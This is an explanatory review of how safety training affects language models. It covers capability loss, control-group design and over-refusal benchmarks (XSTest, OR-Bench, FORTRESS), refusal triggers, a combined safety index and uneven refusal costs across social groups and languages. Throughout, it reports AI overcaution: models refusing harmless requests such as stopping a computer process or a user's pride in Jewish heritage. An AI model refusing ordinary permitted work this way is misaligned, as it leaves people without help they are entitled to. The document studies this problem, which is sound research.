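The first unit of strength improves alignment a lot and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while going from 4 to 8 lowers accuracy by 26 points and improves alignment almost not at all. Wolf and colleagues found curves of both shapes in Llama 2 13B, using questions on law, medicine and computer science. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the model's behaviour from mostly bad to mostly good, with only a moderate loss of accuracy.

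The argument depends on the nudges having random effects on other skills. That is plausible for one large push in a fixed direction, but training takes many small steps and can correct the damage along the way. Pretraining updates, Beacon's penalty and the retain loss in circuit breakers all make such corrections, and circuit breakers kept capability scores within about 1%. Wolf and colleagues note that a single step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering, but accept that fine-tuning need not add random noise to other behaviours, which gives it an advantage in preserving helpfulness.

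### What a fair test needs

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance from the base model, and attributes the whole drop to safety training. A control group would show whether that is right. It would be a copy of the same base model, trained for just as long on harmless data, with answers of the same length and style and the same learning rate. The drop then splits into two parts:

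A_base − A_safe = (A_base − A_control) + (A_control − A_safe)

The effect of safety data on capability is measured by comparing the safety-trained model with a control trained on harmless data, using the same test. If the base model scores 60, the control 52 and the safety-trained model 50, the total drop is 10 points, but safety accounts for only 2 of them. If the scores are instead 60, 66 and 62, there is no safety tax under the definition in *SAVeR²*, because the safety-trained model scores higher than the base model, but it still scores 4 points lower than the control.

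For DirectRefusal, the control would need 1,000 harmless questions with equally short, fixed thinking and brief answers. If s1.1 also lost about 31 points after training on these, the short answers would explain the loss. *STAIR* comes close to such a test by varying the share of safety data in its first stage of training. More safety data made the model safer but less helpful, though it remained better than the original on both measures.

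The benchmarks should also differ from the training data. If the harmless examples include school mathematics, a good score on school mathematics is weak evidence that other skills survived. The test must allow long answers too. Xie and colleagues set a limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer combined, and their starting model scored 28.7% on a broad knowledge test where an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%. The starting model may have run out of tokens on many questions, in which case its score partly measured how briefly it could think and answer.

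Small differences between scores need more careful statistics than they usually get. A score of 40% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Repeating the training also matters. Xie and colleagues report two accuracy figures after training on 600 original DirectRefusal examples, 16.4% and 29.0%.

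## Does safety training make a model refuse harmless requests?

To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a gardener's question about how to kill weeds. Capability tests don't measure over-refusal, and a random sample of everyday requests reveals little about it because most models refuse very few of them. Researchers also include harmful requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

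### Matched questions in XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, as in killing time at an airport. Others are about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or a historical event. The researchers changed as few words as possible to produce 200 harmful counterparts. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, becomes a question about killing a person.

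Röttger and colleagues read every answer and sorted it into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might object to killing time and then suggest ways to pass the time.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
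| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that place a violent act in a safe setting such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a dangerous-sounding word without accounting for the rest of the sentence. If "killing" appeared almost only in harmful requests during safety training, the word alone could cause a refusal. The researchers couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data.

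On XSTest, GPT-4 fully refused as many harmful questions as Llama 2 without its system prompt, but fewer than half as many harmless ones. Even in 2023, two models could be about equally safe on this test and differ a lot in over-refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from one another.

### OR-Bench and the correlation of 2024

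Writing questions by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *OR-Bench*. They used Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, to generate 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and to rewrite each one as five requests that only sound harmful. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. About 1,000 of them, which at least three leading models had refused, form a hard set. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts.

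The vote accepted 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were harmful, the vote would accept 16 of them and 864 harmless ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard set, which contains only prompts that several models refused, because models refuse harmful prompts more often. Some of the refusals counted there as over-refusals may therefore be correct.

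Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard set and the harmful prompts. They ranked the models on each and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for refusing harmful prompts, and 1, 3, 2 and 4 for refusing harmless ones. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. For the 32 real models, ρ was 0.89. Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too.

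From one version of a model to the next, refusals of harmless and harmful prompts often rose or fell together. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the hard harmless prompts and the January 2024 version only 12.7%, but the later version also refused just 62% of the harmful prompts. Google's Gemini refused 9.7% of the hard harmless prompts in version 1.0 Pro and 88.0% in 1.5 Pro, and became much safer. The GPT-4 models were an exception, refusing about as few harmless prompts as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo but considerably more harmful ones.

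Input defences, as well as training, can make a model over-refuse, and the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones is much worse for some models than for others. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. SmoothLLM, which votes over the responses to altered copies of the prompt, raised both rates slightly.

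### Does the correlation still hold?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) measured how often each of 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The table shows the OR-Bench results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
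| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek and Llama fit a trade-off, but Qwen did well on both measures and the Indian model Airavata did badly on both. Across all the models, the correlation between the two failure rates was −0.03, whereas a strict trade-off would give one close to −1. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are nearly independent.

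Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. They used the Pearson correlation, which a single extreme model can shift a lot, and Airavata refused more than three times as many harmless prompts as any other model. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.38. A rank correlation, the type used in the 2024 study, is about −0.32 with Airavata included. The audit's two AI judges also disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe, and such noise pushes a correlation towards zero.

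These open models therefore still show a trade-off, but a much weaker one than Cui and colleagues found. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Llama-2-7B refused 10.4% of the full OR-Bench collection in the audit, but 87.4% of the hard set in 2024. The audit also left out closed models, which made up much of the earlier sample, so the old pattern may persist among them.

Models from different companies differ in far more than their safety training, so neither correlation can isolate the effect of that training. Researchers have to compare the same model before and after safety training to measure it.

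### How harmless phrases become refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues made such comparisons and proposed a broader cause of over-refusal than lexical overfitting. A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless language. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate any part of it with refusing. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

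Suppose "create a video" appears in 20 harmful training requests and no harmless ones. A refusal follows the phrase every time, just as it follows "fake testimonial". The refusals don't distinguish the two phrases, so the model could learn to refuse requests containing either one. If the developer adds 20 harmless requests containing "create a video", a refusal follows that phrase only half of the time but still follows "fake testimonial" every time. Adding thousands of harmless requests about cookery or history would not help as much, because few of them would mention a video.

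To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training request, then rewrite what remained at three levels, each further from the original. They trained a Llama-3 model whose refusals had already been removed on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The refusals had a weight of 0.2 in the training loss.

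Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless remainders. Afterwards it refused 71.4% of them, 70.6% of the closest rewrites and 45.4% of the most distant ones. The lower rate on the most distant rewrites would fit a model that had learned to refuse particular phrases and situations, but it is not conclusive, because those rewrites are also vaguer and may sound less suspicious.

Xue and colleagues also found evidence in the activations of a Llama-2 model. They took harmless requests from Koala, a collection of ordinary conversations, and measured how closely each one's activations resembled those of the refusal triggers, using average cosine similarity over the later layers. The requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits the explanation, though similar activations could be a sign of over-refusal without being its cause.

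### Training on matched harmless requests

The proposed remedy is to train the model on the harmless remainders, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 of these matched examples with training on about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table gives the results for the same Llama-3 model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before training | With general data | With matched data |
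|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched data prevented most of the damage on mathematics and databases with about a ninetieth as many examples. But the model still refused four times as many ordinary chat requests as it had before training, and it refused more than half of the hard prompts. It also answered more harmful requests than the model trained with general data.

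Matched data's advantage over general data is probably smaller in practice than it looks here. A model that refuses almost every school mathematics problem has had unusually clumsy safety training, and few developers would release it. With reinforcement learning, general data did much less harm. The model refused only 6.7% of ordinary chat requests, compared with 4.4% with matched data. But it refused 67% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 18% with matched data.

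Xue and colleagues also trained on the more distant rewrites, which better tests whether the match itself matters. As the harmless examples became less similar to the harmful ones, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and then rose to 4.2%. Closely matched examples therefore made the model more willing to answer both kinds of request, but the effect on harmless ones was much larger.

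They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so their rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. For instance, they report that Llama-2-7B refused 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before they applied their own training, while Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, found a rate of 87.4%.

### Hardening Nemotron

*Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (Scale AI, 1 December 2026) describes safety training on two of NVIDIA's open-weight models. Scale AI supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The paper gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs a model on a network with no outside connection, so no provider's filter is in place. The model should summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant but decline to explain how to cause one, even if the analyst calls the request a training exercise.

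The first test used FORTRESS, Scale's benchmark for risks to national security and public safety. Its 500 dangerous prompts produce an adversarial risk score, and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them produce an over-refusal score. Lower is better on both. Scale first used supervised fine-tuning to train Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. It then added synthetic examples with reasoning and applied DPO. The results below are for the model with reasoning switched on.

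| Stage | Adversarial risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

The first stage lowered the risk score by 5 points without adding refusals. The later stages lowered it by a further 5.5 points but raised over-refusal by 4.5 percentage points. Circuit breakers also nearly tripled Llama-3's refusals of ordinary chat requests. Lightning's accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond did not drop.

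Part of the risk can evidently be removed with little downside when the training data include borderline and harmless prompts, as the refusal-trigger explanation predicts. But Scale did not train a version without those prompts, so the result can't confirm that they were responsible. Scale also built both the benchmark and the training data, which may resemble each other more than either resembles real users' requests.

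### Declining to profile people

Scale's second experiment, on profiling, had a better outcome. A model profiles people when it scores or sorts them by traits it guesses, such as religion or national origin. For example, marking job candidates who are probably foreign-born is profiling, but ranking them by interview score is not. Scale wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task that involved no profiling. It then trained a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, using reinforcement learning with reasoning switched off.

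Bolt declined 8% of profiling requests on the first try before training and 59% afterwards. It completed 99.8% of their lawful counterparts both before and after training. The trained model also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, which Scale had left out of the training data, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden tasks. Its instruction-following scores changed by no more than the margin of error, but it refused slightly more harmless requests than before on a separate over-refusal benchmark.

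Lawful requests usually far outnumber unlawful ones, which changes what these percentages mean for a business. Suppose an employer sends Bolt 1,000 profiling requests and 100,000 lawful ones, and the model carries out every profiling request it doesn't decline.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling requests declined | 80 | 590 |
| Profiling requests carried out | 920 | 410 |
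| Lawful requests not completed | 200 | 200 |

Training makes Bolt refuse another 510 profiling requests without making it refuse more lawful ones. Before training, only 80 of the 280 requests it refused were profiling requests. After training, 590 of 790 were, so a refusal is a much better sign that something was wrong with the request. Bolt still carries out 410 profiling requests.

The result is sensitive to very small changes in the completion rate. If the rate had dropped from 99.8% to 99.3%, Bolt would have failed to complete another 500 lawful requests, almost as many as the profiling requests it newly declined. On a test of 260 lawful twins, that drop would be about one request, so a developer would need a much larger test to rule out such a drop.

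Lightning's over-refusal score covers only harmless prompts that closely resemble dangerous ones, so its effect on a company depends on how many such prompts the company receives. The rise from 8.0% to 12.5% would add 90 refusals if 2,000 of a company's 100,000 lawful requests were of that kind, and 4,500 if all of them were. A company that works with hazardous chemicals would probably notice the change more than a travel agency would.

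### Combining both errors in one score

A buyer comparing many models may want a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, R, with the share of harmless requests that it answers, C. It uses a mean that gives more weight to refusal. In its simplest form, such a score is

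S = wR + (1 − w)C

where w is the weight on refusal. The choice of w can decide which model comes first, as three invented models show.

| Invented model | R | C | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 70% | 84.0 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| Balanced | 88% | 96% | 92.0 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

The cautious model scores higher than the balanced one once w exceeds about 0.72, even though it refuses 30% of harmless requests. At w = 0.9, a model that refuses everything also scores higher than the balanced model. A heavy weight on refusal may suit a public service that faces many attackers, but it would be a poor fit for a toxicology laboratory. Some providers offer the same model under different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, to avoid choosing one balance for everybody.

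Artificial Analysis justifies the emphasis on refusal by noting that the first version of its index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Bolt's improvement on profiling would therefore not affect its score. Counting refusals is also simplest when requests have no legitimate use. For dual-use questions, a safe-completion can give partial help instead of a bare refusal, and a simple count might not include this in the model's favour.

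The index doesn't test open and closed models under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis sends requests to closed models through their developers' services, where filters may block them, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since someone who wants to misuse an open model can also run it without classifiers. But a closed model's higher score may come from its filters rather than its safety training.

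### Who bears the cost?

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. The rate was 16.3% for prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% for those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who said they were proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. People in the groups that safety training is meant to protect can therefore find it harder to talk about themselves.

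Language matters as well. In August 2026, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared the cost of safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and translated harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. For each model, they made a second version without the refusal direction, to stand in for a model with no safety training. A judge model then decided which version's answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost in a language L is

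Cost(L) = P(the version without safety training wins | L)

The researchers compared each language with itself, so a model should not appear to have a higher Safety Cost in Thai just because it is worse at Thai than at English. They also measured how much safer the safety-trained version was against jailbreaks in each language.

In most of the models, Safety Cost was higher for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. Many of them also got less protection, a combination Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. In Chinese, the gain in safety was nearly the same as in English, but Safety Cost was still higher in most models. The differences were largest in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, both designed for many languages, and smaller in Llama 3.3.

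Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness on the hard OR-Bench prompts. On the other two sets of prompts, the safety-trained version refused only slightly more often than the version without safety training, yet the judge often preferred the latter's answers. When both versions answered, the judge's usual reasons were that the preferred answer gave more practical steps or covered the subject more fully. Safety training may therefore make answers less useful in ways that refusal rates don't measure.

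Qwen3 was the exception, with a Safety Cost of 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese and 45.0% in Thai. Yoon and colleagues don't regard the lower figure as better treatment of Thai speakers, because the model's safety training had less effect in most other languages. Speakers of those languages lost less helpfulness but were also more exposed to harmful answers.

These percentages are easier to compare with one another than to interpret on their own. Two equally helpful versions would each win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so a Safety Cost of 45% does not mean that safety training made 45% of the answers worse. Removing the refusal direction may also change behaviour unrelated to safety.

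To check their method, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on data that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one copy and ordinary multilingual instructions for the other. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the four other languages they could test. This matches the pattern in the larger Qwen3 model and suggests that safety training in English affects English speakers most. It does not confirm the higher Safety Costs for other languages in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Confirming those would require the same controlled comparison with safety data in several languages.
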